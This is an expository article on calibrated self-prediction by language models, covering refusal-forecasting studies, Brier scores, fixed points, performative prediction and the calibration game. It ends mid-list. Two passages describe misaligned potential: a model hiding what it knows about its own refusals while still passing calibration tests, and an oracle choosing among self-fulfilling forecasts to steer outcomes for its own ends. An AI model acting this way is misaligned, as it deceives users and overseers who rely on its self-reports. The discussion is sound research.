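# Calibrated self-prediction when an AI's forecast of its own behavior influences that behavior

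## What it means to forecast one's own behavior with calibration

Calibrated self-prediction means giving probabilities for one's own future behavior that match how often the behavior then occurs. The standards for judging probability forecasts come from statistics, where they developed largely around weather forecasting. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but an AI system's forecast of its own behavior can influence what the system does.

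A language model, which generates text by sampling from a probability distribution, may or may not answer a user who asks for the chemical ratios in common explosives. The user can ask it beforehand whether it will. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested such predictions with 300 requests on sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The model first predicted whether it would refuse, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and rated the harm in the request. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include the prediction, and a classifier labeled the reply as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

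A forecast is meaningful only if the event it predicts is defined. Gondil counted partial refusals, which decline one thing and offer another, as refusals. Counting only full refusals changed the measured accuracy of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 15 to 32 percentage points, even though the predictions and replies were the same.

Models can also predict behavior other than refusal. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gave models ethical dilemmas with two options, ran each model ten times with written reasoning to see how often it picked each option, and then had it predict its choice without reasoning first. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict rates, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given academic subject when a user pushed back. Task success is harder to classify as a model's own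 behavior, since it depends on the world as much as on the model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who, before handing a faulty authentication service to a coding agent, wants to know how likely the agent is to fix it. The agent could predict every edit it will make and still be wrong about whether the fix works.

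Forecasting one's own behavior is different from estimating confidence in an answer already given. In *Language Models Mostly Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. Because the answer was already fixed, the estimate could not affect whether it was correct.

Naphade and colleagues describe the model as a policy π(a|s), the probability that it writes the word a after the text s, and treat self-prediction as computing some quantity from π and s. When a model forecasts whether it will refuse a request, that quantity is the probability that a whole reply, drawn word by word from π, is classified as a refusal. An experimenter can estimate this probability by giving the model the same request a thousand times and counting the refusals. Weather forecasts lack this advantage, since nobody can rerun a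 day to find the "true" probability of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, set aside the notion of a true probability as unnecessary.

### Calibration, resolution and the scores

Dawid calls a forecaster well calibrated if, of the events given a probability of 30 percent, about 30 percent happen in the long run, and likewise for every other value. To write this down, let a model make N forecasts and put all occasions with the same stated probability pₖ into group k. The group holds a share wₖ of all occasions, and the act occurs in a fraction qₖ of the group. Calibration then means

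qₖ = pₖ for every group k,

give or take sampling noise. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from one another in what actually happens. With r for the frequency of the act over all N occasions,

resolution = Σₖ wₖ (qₖ − r)².

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared distance between each forecast pᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the act occurs and 0 if it does not:

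Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts in 1973, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) records:

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ (qₖ − r)² + r(1 − r).

The average squared miss of a set of probability forecasts equals the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty of the event itself. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. Group the forecasts by their stated probability pₖ, and let qₖ be the fraction of each group for which the event happens. Those forecasts miss by 1 − pₖ and the others miss by pₖ, so the group's average squared miss is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ². This rearranges to (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). Averaged over the groups, the first term is the calibration error and the second is r(1 − r) minus the resolution, where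 r is the overall rate of the event. The uncertainty term r(1 − r) depends on the climate in weather forecasting, but on the forecaster's own behavior in self-prediction.

Experiments on language models more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |pₖ − qₖ|.

Researchers usually group forecasts into bands here, and pₖ is the average forecast in each band. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions that a supplied text cannot answer, uses this formula, but it scores a model's confidence in an answer or refusal the model has just written. ECE has no resolution term.

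A small example shows how much that omission matters. Suppose a model refuses 300 of 1,000 requests. If it forecasts a 30 percent chance of refusal every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user learns only its overall refusal rate. Now suppose it forecasts 95 percent for 301 of the requests, of which it refuses 286, and 2 percent for the other 699, of which it refuses 14. These forecasts are also calibrated, to within rounding, and they let nearly every user know what to expect. If the model sorted the requests just as well but labeled the two groups 60 and 30 percent, its forecasts would be miscalibrated.

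| Forecasts | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 2 or 95 percent | about 0 | 0.182 | 0.028 | about 0 |
| 30 or 60 percent | 0.092 | 0.182 | 0.120 | 0.30 |

The constant forecast has a much better ECE than the third forecaster's badly labelled one, but a worse Brier score. For most purposes the Brier score gives the right ranking, because someone who has watched the third forecaster for a while can read "60" as 95 and "30" as 2, while no relabelling can make a constant forecast distinguish between cases. On these grounds, Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that the Brier score should be the test of expertise. They split the score into the sum of calibration error and "refinement", the average variance inside the groups. Refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution, so their two-part split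 agrees with the three-part one.

Many calibrated forecasts fall between the constant one and the sharp one, and a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can choose among them. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) illustrates this with weather that stays the same as the day before with probability 0.8. An honest expert forecasts an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. An expert who blurs the two cases into forecasts of 60 and 40 percent also passes a calibration test over ten days, while one who exaggerates to 100 and 0 percent fails. More generally, the paper shows that for processes whose statistics are stable over time, an informed expert can pass in the long run with any forecasts made by merging truthful ones in the right proportions. A model that knew precisely which requests it would refuse could therefore hide most of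 that knowledge and still pass a calibration test.

### When the forecast reaches the act

Reading "60" as 95 corrects the forecast only if relabeling it doesn't change the model's behavior. If an operator shows the model the corrected number before it replies, the model acts under a different forecast from the one the operator studied, and the old frequencies may no longer hold.

The response function g(p) describes this dependence. It gives the probability of the act if the forecast is set to p, with the request and everything else held fixed. The frequency qₖ instead describes the occasions on which the model happened to forecast pₖ, and the requests on those occasions may be very different from the ones that led to other forecasts. For example, a model that forecasts a 95 percent chance of refusing dangerous requests and a 2 percent chance of refusing harmless ones has a steep calibration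 curve. Its response function for each request may still be flat, so that it would refuse a dangerous request just as often if "2 percent" were pasted in front of it. To learn g, an experimenter has to change the forecast and measure how often the act occurs.

If g(p), the probability of a behavior given a forecast p, is flat, the forecast has no effect on the behavior and self-prediction is ordinary forecasting. But suppose that g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p for refusing some request. A forecast of 30 percent then leads to refusal 38 percent of the time, so it is too low. A forecast of 80 percent raises the refusal rate to 68 percent but is still too high. Only a forecast of 50 percent matches the refusal rate it produces. A value like this, where g(p) = p, is called a fixed point. The function can also slope downward, in which case a higher forecast makes refusal less likely.

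Machine learning researchers study this dependence under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the general framework, with examples such as traffic forecasts that reroute traffic. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) covers the setting closest to g, in which the chance of an outcome can be any function of a case's features and the published prediction, but the prediction does not change the features. For example, when a doctor announces a patient's risk of heart disease, the patient's age and smoking history stay the same, but the announcement may change the treatment and therefore the risk.

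A language model's forecast can influence its behavior most directly by being in the text the model reads. The model generates each word based on everything already in its context, so a forecast made earlier in the same conversation is part of the input to the behavior it predicts. The forecast may make the reply more consistent with what the model has already written, or it may have no effect.

A forecast can also influence behavior through the people who see it. A user who sees "95 percent likely to refuse" may reword the request or take it elsewhere. Gondil proposes having a human review requests with low-confidence predictions before the system replies. In Kaddour and colleagues' example, the engineer may do a task herself if the AI predicts it will probably fail, which leaves no outcome to score the forecast against. The system's records then cover only delegated tasks, and calibration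 on those is weak evidence of calibration on the tasks people kept.

Training affects behavior more slowly but more broadly. When developers train a model on records of its own behavior to improve its self-predictions, they change the weights, the numbers inside the model that also produce the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training could improve narrow self-predictions while changing the predicted behavior, so that the tuned model partly described the model as it was before training. Here a forecast need not affect the act it refers to, but the training changes how a later version acts.

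Whether the first two routes are open depends on who sees the forecast and when. A forecast is sealed if whoever produces the outcome does not see it until the outcome is settled, and visible if they see it before acting and it can influence what they do. Gondil's fresh conversation is one way to seal a forecast. The distinction comes from game theory, where *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls visible forecasts "leaky". In the paper's standard game, the forecaster and the acting player move at the same time, each knowing only the history. In the leaky game, the acting player moves second and can base its choice on the history and the forecast just made.

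They also point out that hiding a forecast achieves nothing if the forecaster follows a deterministic procedure that the player can run too. This matters for AI systems because two copies of one language model share all their weights. Even in a fresh conversation that doesn't contain the forecast, the acting copy could in principle ask itself the forecasting question and arrive at roughly the sealed number. Sealing the forecast also makes the measurement cleaner but less realistic, since a deployed model can often see its earlier statements. Gondil concedes this limitation.

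### The next token and the whole act

In one narrow sense every language model already forecasts itself perfectly. Before each token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token a = exp(zₐ/T) / Σ_b exp(z_b/T).

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. As *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) notes, T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and lower values make it more peaked. At T = 1, a token to which the model assigns 30 percent appears 30 percent of the time because the sampler draws it with that probability. This calibration is trivial, since the response function is g(p) = p for every p and any change in the assigned probability changes the frequency to match. At other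 temperatures, even this trivial calibration fails. With two candidate tokens at 30 and 70 percent, setting T to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the first token appears about 16 percent of the time.

This differs from the more familiar finding, reviewed in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), that models are typically calibrated about next tokens right after their initial training on text. That finding is about how well the model's probabilities match text from the outside world, and it could have turned out otherwise.

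The trivial guarantee already stops short of the second word. To get the chance that the second word of a reply is "cannot", one must take every possible first word, multiply its probability by the probability of "cannot" after it, and add up the products. The model computes the second factor only for the first word it actually drew. For a whole act the sum runs over complete replies:

P(refusal | x) = Σ p(z | x), over all replies z to the request x that count as refusals.

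Nakkiran and colleagues use a sum of this form for classes of answers with the same meaning, and they point out that a language model does not explicitly output its confidence in such a class. An experimenter can estimate the sum by sampling many replies. To state the number in advance, the model needs some internal way to estimate it without sampling, and whether training provides one is an empirical question.

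A stated forecast is also text. When a model answers a question about refusing with "30 percent", it samples those characters from its distribution over replies to that question. If it assigns probability 0.8 to writing "30", then 0.8 is its chance of writing "30". Nothing in the sampling procedure connects either number to how often the model refuses in another conversation.

A model's actions can fail to match the probability it states, even when the prompt supplies the right number. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, and the model put probability 0.678 on heads. Across five common families of distributions, it correctly stated the type and parameters of its target distribution in 90 to 100 percent of cases, but its samples were still far off. Larger models without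 special training did no better. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports a similar result for models that had to answer "1" with a requested probability. Their first answers were close to a step function of that probability, with one answer given nearly always on one side of a threshold and the other nearly always beyond it. Neither study measures self-prediction, because the models were given the probability and a self-forecaster has to find it unaided. They do show that a model can state a distribution correctly and still not act according to it.

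Developers can try to close the gap by building the forecast into the reply. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to begin each reply with a single token that marks it as a refusal or an answer, so the probability of that token serves as a forecast of whether the model will refuse. The study had to measure calibration separately for the token and the reply, because a refusal token does not guarantee a refusal. The token also stays in the context while the model writes the rest of the reply, so it can influence the behavior it predicts.

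## Forecasts that stay true once they are made

Suppose an operator tells a language model "you have a 30 percent chance of refusing this" before each of a thousand attempts at the same request. If g(p) is the probability that the model refuses after seeing a forecast of p, it will refuse about 1,000 × g(0.3) times, so the forecasts are calibrated only if g(0.3) = 0.3. More generally, if the model sees the same forecast p on occasions that are otherwise alike, that forecast can be calibrated only if p is a fixed point of g, meaning g(p) = p.

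Calibration is a weaker condition when it is measured across different requests. If the operator shows "50 percent" before two equally common requests, and the model then refuses one 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, the forecasts are calibrated as a group but wrong about each request. This is possible because only the average of the two response functions needs a fixed point at 50 percent. Checking whether each request's own response function has a fixed point helps keep such errors from cancelling.

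### Why a continuous response has a fixed point

Suppose g(p), the probability of the act after a forecast of p, is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast always produces a small change in that probability. Let h(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which a forecast of p is too low. Because g(p) is a probability, h(0) = g(0) cannot be negative and h(1) = g(1) − 1 cannot be positive. Since h is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that h(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that p, the forecast matches the probability of the act.

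The economist Herbert Simon illustrated this with a diagram, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce in their survey *Performative Prediction*. The diagram is a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

The proof also suggests a way to search for a fixed point. The experimenter first shows the model a forecast that it will refuse 50 percent of the time. If it refuses more often than that, there is a fixed point above 50 percent, and if less often, there is one below. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again, and ten steps narrow the location to about a tenth of a percentage point, provided the experimenter runs enough trials at each step to tell whether the forecast was too high or too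 low.

With more than two options, a forecast is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. If a model can answer, refuse or ask a clarifying question, the list has three probabilities, and each possible forecast corresponds to a point in a triangle. The pencil argument shows that some forecasts get the refusals right and that some get the clarifying questions right, but not that any one forecast gets everything right. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, guarantees that such a forecast exists if the model's actual probabilities vary continuously with the forecast, because a continuous map from the triangle into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The same holds for any larger number of options.

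Brouwer's theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find that point. Suppose the probability of refusing equals the forecast for answering, the probability of asking equals the forecast for refusing, and the probability of answering equals the forecast for asking. The only forecast that comes true is one third for each. An operator who starts with "certain to answer" and keeps replacing the forecast with the result gets "certain to refuse", "certain to ask", and then "certain to answer" again. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the general problem is PPAD-hard if the response can amplify changes in the forecast, meaning it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

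### Correcting a forecast again and again

If a model's response function for some request is g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, it refuses 20 percent of the time when shown a refusal forecast of 0 percent and 60 percent of the time when shown one of 100 percent. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.4p gives the only fixed point, p = 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.

An operator who didn't know the formula could still get there. Starting from a forecast of 0, the operator measures refusals at 0.2 and makes that the new forecast. The model then refuses at a rate of 0.28, and the next two rounds give 0.312 and 0.3248. Each round shrinks the distance to 1/3 by a factor of 0.4, the slope of the line. For any straight line with slope b and fixed point p*, the forecast after n rounds satisfies

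pₙ − p* = bⁿ (p₀ − p*).

A smooth curve is nearly straight close to its fixed point, so the slope there determines how repeated correction changes a forecast that starts nearby.

| Slope at the fixed point | Effect of repeated correction |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | The forecast approaches from one side |
| Between −1 and 0 | It overshoots, alternates between too high and too low, and closes in |
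| Exactly −1, on a straight line | It alternates between two values forever |
| Below −1 | It alternates and moves farther away |
| Above 1 | It moves away on one side |

A straight line that stays between 0 and 1 can't be steeper than 1 in either direction, so divergence requires a bent curve. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time for forecasts up to 0.3 and 10 percent of the time for forecasts above 0.7, with a straight line of slope −2 in between. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right. If each result becomes the next forecast, starting at 0.51 gives 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.18, and then alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. An operator who saw only the alternation might wrongly conclude that no forecast is accurate.

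Moving the forecast only halfway toward each new measurement helps here because it changes the slope from b to (1 + b)/2. A slope of −2 becomes −0.5, so the forecast settles at 0.5. But a slope of 2 only falls to 1.5, and the forecast still moves away from the value that would make it true.

Economists worked through similar arithmetic in models of farm prices. Poitras traces these "cobweb" models back to 1930 in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*. In the simplest version, farmers plant according to last season's price, so a high price leads to a large harvest and then a low price. The slope relating this season's price to last season's is negative, and prices settle only if it is above −1.

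The machine learning counterpart of repeated correction is retraining, in which a developer deploys a model, collects data that the deployment has altered, trains a new model on the data and repeats. *Performative Prediction* shows that this process converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the gradient of the loss depends on the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the simplest case that *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* considers, γ and β both equal 1 and each retrained model matches the outcome its predecessor caused. Retraining is then the same procedure as repeated correction, and the condition requires the slope of g to be less than 1 in magnitude everywhere.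 All of this assumes that g stays fixed, but g may change if the developer fine-tunes the model whose behavior is being forecast.

### Agents that decide by a threshold

For some agents, the forecast fully determines the act, so g takes only the values 0 and 1. A contrarian that acts only if the forecast is below 0.5 has no fixed point, because any forecast below 0.5 makes the act certain and any other forecast rules it out. The existence proof fails here because h jumps from 0.5 to −0.5 without passing through zero. The best single forecast is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 every time, for a Brier score of 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a coin toss. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves, without assuming continuity, that a forecaster who randomizes can do better on average.

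People who act on forecasts can create the same problem without trying to defy them. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives the example of doctors who treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a patient has a 60 percent chance of a complication without treatment and a 20 percent chance with it, and the doctors treat anyone whose forecast is above 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent leads to treatment, which lowers the true risk to 20 percent, while a forecast of 20 percent leads to no treatment and a true risk of 60 percent. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites a similar jump in real data from public schools in Wisconsin, where students' likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at a cutoff in the predicted score.

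A compliant agent does the reverse of the contrarian: it acts if the forecast is at least 0.5 and otherwise doesn't. Its response function g jumps just as far, but upward, and has two fixed points, 0 and 1. The contrarian's response function jumps downward, which lets it skip over the diagonal, where the response equals the forecast. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, a response function that never decreases has a fixed point even if it has many jumps. To prove this, consider all forecasts p with p ≤ g(p), and let s be the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Each such p satisfies p ≤ g(p) ≤ g(s), since g never decreases, so s ≤ g(s). Applying g to both sides gives g(s) ≤ g(g(s)). So g(s) is itself one of these forecasts, and therefore g(s) ≤ s. The two inequalities together give g(s) = s, so s is a fixed point.

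When an agent complies with forecasts of its behavior, the forecast determines what the agent does, so a forecaster can score perfectly knowing only that the agent complies. Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin on each occasion to decide whether to announce certainty that the agent will act or certainty that it won't. Every forecast comes true, so the calibration error and the Brier score are both a perfect 0. The resolution is 0.25, the highest possible for an event that happens half the time. A weather forecaster would need extraordinary knowledge of the weather to match this record.

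In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries about how oracles, AI systems built only to answer questions, choose between fixed points. In the paper's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that number the correct probability, but 0.8 is unstable. If the actual probability rises continuously with the announced one, repeatedly correcting a forecast that starts just below 0.8 moves it down to 0.1, and correcting one that starts just above 0.8 moves it up to 0.9. The founder's question doesn't determine which number the oracle should report, so the oracle makes a decision about her future on some other basis. Heitzig fears that a capable system could learn to use this discretion for its own ends, such as bringing about worlds that are easier to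 predict.

Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities. It reports the smallest set that consists of exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of the set as their own forecast and act on it. In the earlier example, g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. If answers must be intervals, and the model refuses 20 percent of the time when it sees no forecast and otherwise reacts to the highest figure in the range it sees, the oracle reports the interval from 20 to 33⅓ percent. This rule leaves the oracle no choice about what to report, but a range is less informative than a single probability. The smallest set can also miss fixed points far from the no-forecast baseline, so Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all. For the startup, the variant's interval would run at least from 0.1 to 0.9, and the founder would learn little from it.

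In the extreme case, g(p) = p for every p, so the behavior occurs with whatever probability the AI forecasts. Every forecast is then correct, and calibration can't distinguish one forecaster from another. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p), so forecasts near 0 or 1 score better regardless of what the forecaster knows. Next-token sampling at temperature 1 is an example, because the model samples each token with the probability it assigned to that token.

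Responses close to this extreme are almost as uninformative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) uses the family g(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*, which has p* as its only fixed point for any α above 0 and becomes g(p) = p at α = 0. Let α be 0.01 and p* be 0.3. If the forecast is 0.8, far from the fixed point, the act happens 79.5 percent of the time. An experimenter would need about 25,000 trials before that half-percentage-point gap reached two standard errors. Passing an ordinary calibration test would therefore be very weak evidence that the forecaster had found 0.3.

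### The dispute over public predictions

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* recounts his argument that any forecast published with authority would invalidate itself by setting off economic activity that changed the outcome. The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model with g(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p reacts to every change in the forecast, yet a forecast of 1/3 still comes true. Morgenstern's conclusion does hold for the contrarian and for other agents whose response jumps across the line g(p) = p without meeting it.

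Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may, and asked when a public prediction can still be correct. They studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to the predicted price. Suppose a prediction of P dollars leads to a price of 9 − 0.5P, because suppliers who expect a high price produce more. A prediction of 9 dollars then leads to a price of 4.50, but a prediction of 6 dollars leads to a price of 6 and is correct. Their general result, that a correct public prediction exists, assumes that prices stay within bounds and depend continuously on the prediction. They concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction.

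The forecaster has to know more than that conclusion suggests. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the correct announcement depends on how far suppliers believe it. If the suppliers in the example had expected 8 dollars and moved only halfway toward the prediction, the correct announcement would be 5.60 instead of 6. A forecaster that misjudged its own credibility would be wrong even with a perfect model of the market. The continuity assumption is also more restrictive than it looks. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

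Simon's reply concerned elections, where a published prediction may draw voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (an underdog effect). If a candidate's vote share depends continuously on the predicted share, then by Brouwer's theorem at least one prediction will come true when published. Lobry (2004), in *Mathématiques et autres disciplines*, tested this on 100 imaginary voters. 45 always vote for candidate A, 35 always vote for B, and 20 "rebels" vote against whichever candidate the prediction favors, or abstain if it is a tie. A prediction of 49 votes or fewer for A produces 65, and a prediction of 50 or more produces 45, so no prediction is correct. Lobry sees no reason why the response should be continuous. The cosmologist John Barrow (1998), in *In short*, objected more broadly that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices.

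Barrow is right about exact correctness, but in a large and varied electorate the error is small. Lobry's rebels all switch at the same point. If they switched one at a time instead, the first might abandon A when the prediction reaches 41 votes, the second at 42, and so on up to the last at 60. A prediction of 52 would then produce 53 votes, and a prediction of 53 would produce 52. There is still no exact fixed point, but nobody would notice an error of one vote in an electorate of millions. Simon's assumption therefore requires voters who differ in when they respond, so that no small change in the prediction moves many of them at once.

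Palacio-Vera's model supports the same conclusion. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road they expect to be crowded. It also contains "trackers", who do the same as others, as in a bank run. A substantial share of hermits produces a stable equilibrium that a public prediction can match. If nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, and a prediction that people believe can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible. A group of contrarians with different thresholds can therefore be forecast correctly, even though a lone contrarian would falsify any forecast.

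A single AI system deciding by a threshold has no crowd to smooth its response, but a language model's random sampling might do so by making the probability of refusal change gradually with the forecast. A fixed point may still not help much if the change is steep. For example, suppose the probability of refusal given a forecast p is g(p) = 1/(1 + exp(100(p − 0.505))). This softened contrarian refuses almost always when the forecast is below 45 percent and almost never when it is above 56. Because the function is continuous, a fixed point exists, and it lies between 50 and 51 percent. The slope there is about −25, which is far too steep for repeated correction to converge. If the forecaster can write only whole percentages, a forecast of 50 produces refusals 62 percent of the time and a forecast of 51 produces them 38 percent of the time, so every available forecast is wrong by at least 12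 points.

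## The calibration game: forecasting against an opponent

To find a forecast that comes true, a forecaster has to know how the agent responds to forecasts, and that response has to stay the same during the search. Statisticians have also asked how well a forecaster can do when neither condition holds, and the agent may change its behavior daily or even try to make the forecasts look bad. The question grew out of a theorem about forecasters who are sure of their own calibration.

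### Dawid's theorem

Dawid considered a coherent forecaster, roughly one who would never accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose him money, and whose probabilities must therefore obey the laws of probability. Each day he gives a probability of rain for the next day, based on everything he has learned so far, including how his earlier forecasts turned out. An auditor checks him on days selected by any rule she likes, such as "days with a forecast near 30 percent" or "days that follow a dry day", provided she decides whether to include each day before she sees its weather. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to passing, meaning that if she selects infinitely many days, the gap between the fraction of those days that are rainy and his average forecast for them will shrink to zero.

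To see why, let yᵢ be 1 if it rains on the i-th selected day and 0 if it doesn't, and let pᵢ be the forecast. Since pᵢ is the forecaster's own probability, he expects the error yᵢ − pᵢ to average zero, whatever has happened before. A running total of such errors is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It remains one if each error is divided by its place in the sequence:

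Uₙ = (y₁ − p₁) + (y₂ − p₂)/2 + … + (yₙ − pₙ)/n.

The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of Uₙ never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. Since Uₙ is a martingale with bounded variance, it converges with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma, a standard result about series, then implies that the average of the errors goes to zero.

This proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, not the actual weather. Dawid found the result damaging to the theory of coherence. Suppose that every day the forecaster names a temperature that he gives the next day's maximum a 50 percent chance of exceeding, and that over several years the maximum exceeds it on 80 percent of days. An onlooker would tell him to name higher temperatures. But he gave each event a 50 percent chance knowing how the earlier ones turned out, so under his own probabilities they are like independent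 tosses of a fair coin, and he would be incoherent if he recalibrated because of a run of heads.

Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know it. Yet a coherent forecaster gives probability zero to his own miscalibration. This breaks what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to something that could well happen. Dawid wanted to keep some form of the rule. He suggested that people treat their own probabilities as they would treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, trusting it while it works and replacing it when its record becomes poor. He admitted that this is also incoherent and might not improve calibration.

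In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but saw little to worry about. Coherence requires only that a person's beliefs fit together. Someone who is sure that it will rain on odd-numbered days and stay dry on even-numbered ones is coherent, and will be proved wrong within days. Kadane also doubted that anyone could have the beliefs the theorem assumes, since the forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible future observation, and even to meteorological theories that nobody has yet proposed. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem describes people, but it applies less well to a computer program, which can follow a fixed rule from data to forecasts.

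### Weather that depends on the forecast

Dawid left one way out. Perhaps some coherent forecaster would in fact be calibrated whatever happened, so that his certainty was justified. He called this doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a note of one page by letting the weather depend on the forecast. If the forecaster gives rain a probability of a, it rains with probability f(a), where

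f(a) = a + 1/2 if a is between 0 and 1/2, inclusive,

f(a) = 1 − a if a is above 1/2.

A forecast of 20 percent makes the chance of rain 70 percent, a forecast of 50 percent makes rain certain, and a forecast of 80 percent makes the chance 20 percent. On the days when the forecast is a, rain behaves like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability f(a), so its frequency approaches f(a), which never equals a. The upper line always adds one half, and the lower line would give f(a) = a only at 1/2, where it doesn't apply. So f is a response function with no fixed point, like the contrarian's.

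Oakes's function rules out exact calibration, but a forecaster can come very close. For example, one who says "51 percent" every day sees rain on 49 percent of days. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* uses the contrarian's harsher rule, under which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. No forecast comes close to calibration under that rule.

Even so, a careless audit can miss the failure. One of Dawid's examples is a Bayesian who treats the days as independent and initially considers every rate of rain equally likely. After r wet days out of n, this forecaster's probability of rain the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Under the harsher rule, with snow in place of rain, the forecasts run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and dry days alternate with snowy ones. Half the days are snowy and the forecasts approach 50 percent, so an auditor who groups all forecasts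 near 50 percent finds nothing wrong. If she separates the forecasts below 50 percent from the rest, she finds that it snowed after every low forecast and never after the others.

Belot calls this check high-low calibration and shows that a forecaster typically fails it, in the topologist's sense of "typically". The proof uses a game in which two players build an infinite record of snowy and dry days for a forecasting program, taking turns to add a stretch of days of any finite length. Player 1 wants the program to pass on the finished record, and Player 2 wants it to fail. On each of her turns, Player 2 adds days that contradict the forecasts until the average error is at least 25 points, either on the days with low forecasts or on the others. She can always reach that error by adding enough days, however long Player 1's last stretch was. She does this infinitely often, so the errors never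 settle down to zero and she wins. By a known theorem about such games, the records on which the program passes therefore form a "meagre" set, which topologists regard as negligible. There are only countably many computer programs, and countably many meagre sets together are still meagre, so on a typical record every program fails.

Mark Schervish had earlier shown that uncountably many records defeat every computable forecaster, and Dawid had replied that any computable Bayesian gives such records a total probability of zero. Their exchange left it unclear how rare these records are. Belot's theorem uses a topological standard, by which they are typical. That standard is odd for weather, because Player 2 could also repeatedly add a very long snowy stretch and then a very long dry one. A typical record therefore has no long-run frequency of snow, and a record made by tossing a fair coin is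 atypical. For forecasts of an agent's behavior, it matters more whether the agent reacts to the forecast, because an agent that does can produce a bad record whether or not such records are typical.

### The rules of the game

All of these forecasters announce a single number determined by past events. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra let the forecaster randomize its forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the resulting game in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. Each round goes as follows.

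1. Both players know every earlier forecast and outcome.
2. The forecaster chooses odds over possible forecasts, such as a 40 percent chance of announcing "30 percent" and a 60 percent chance of announcing "50 percent".
3. The opponent sees those odds and chooses the probability of the event.
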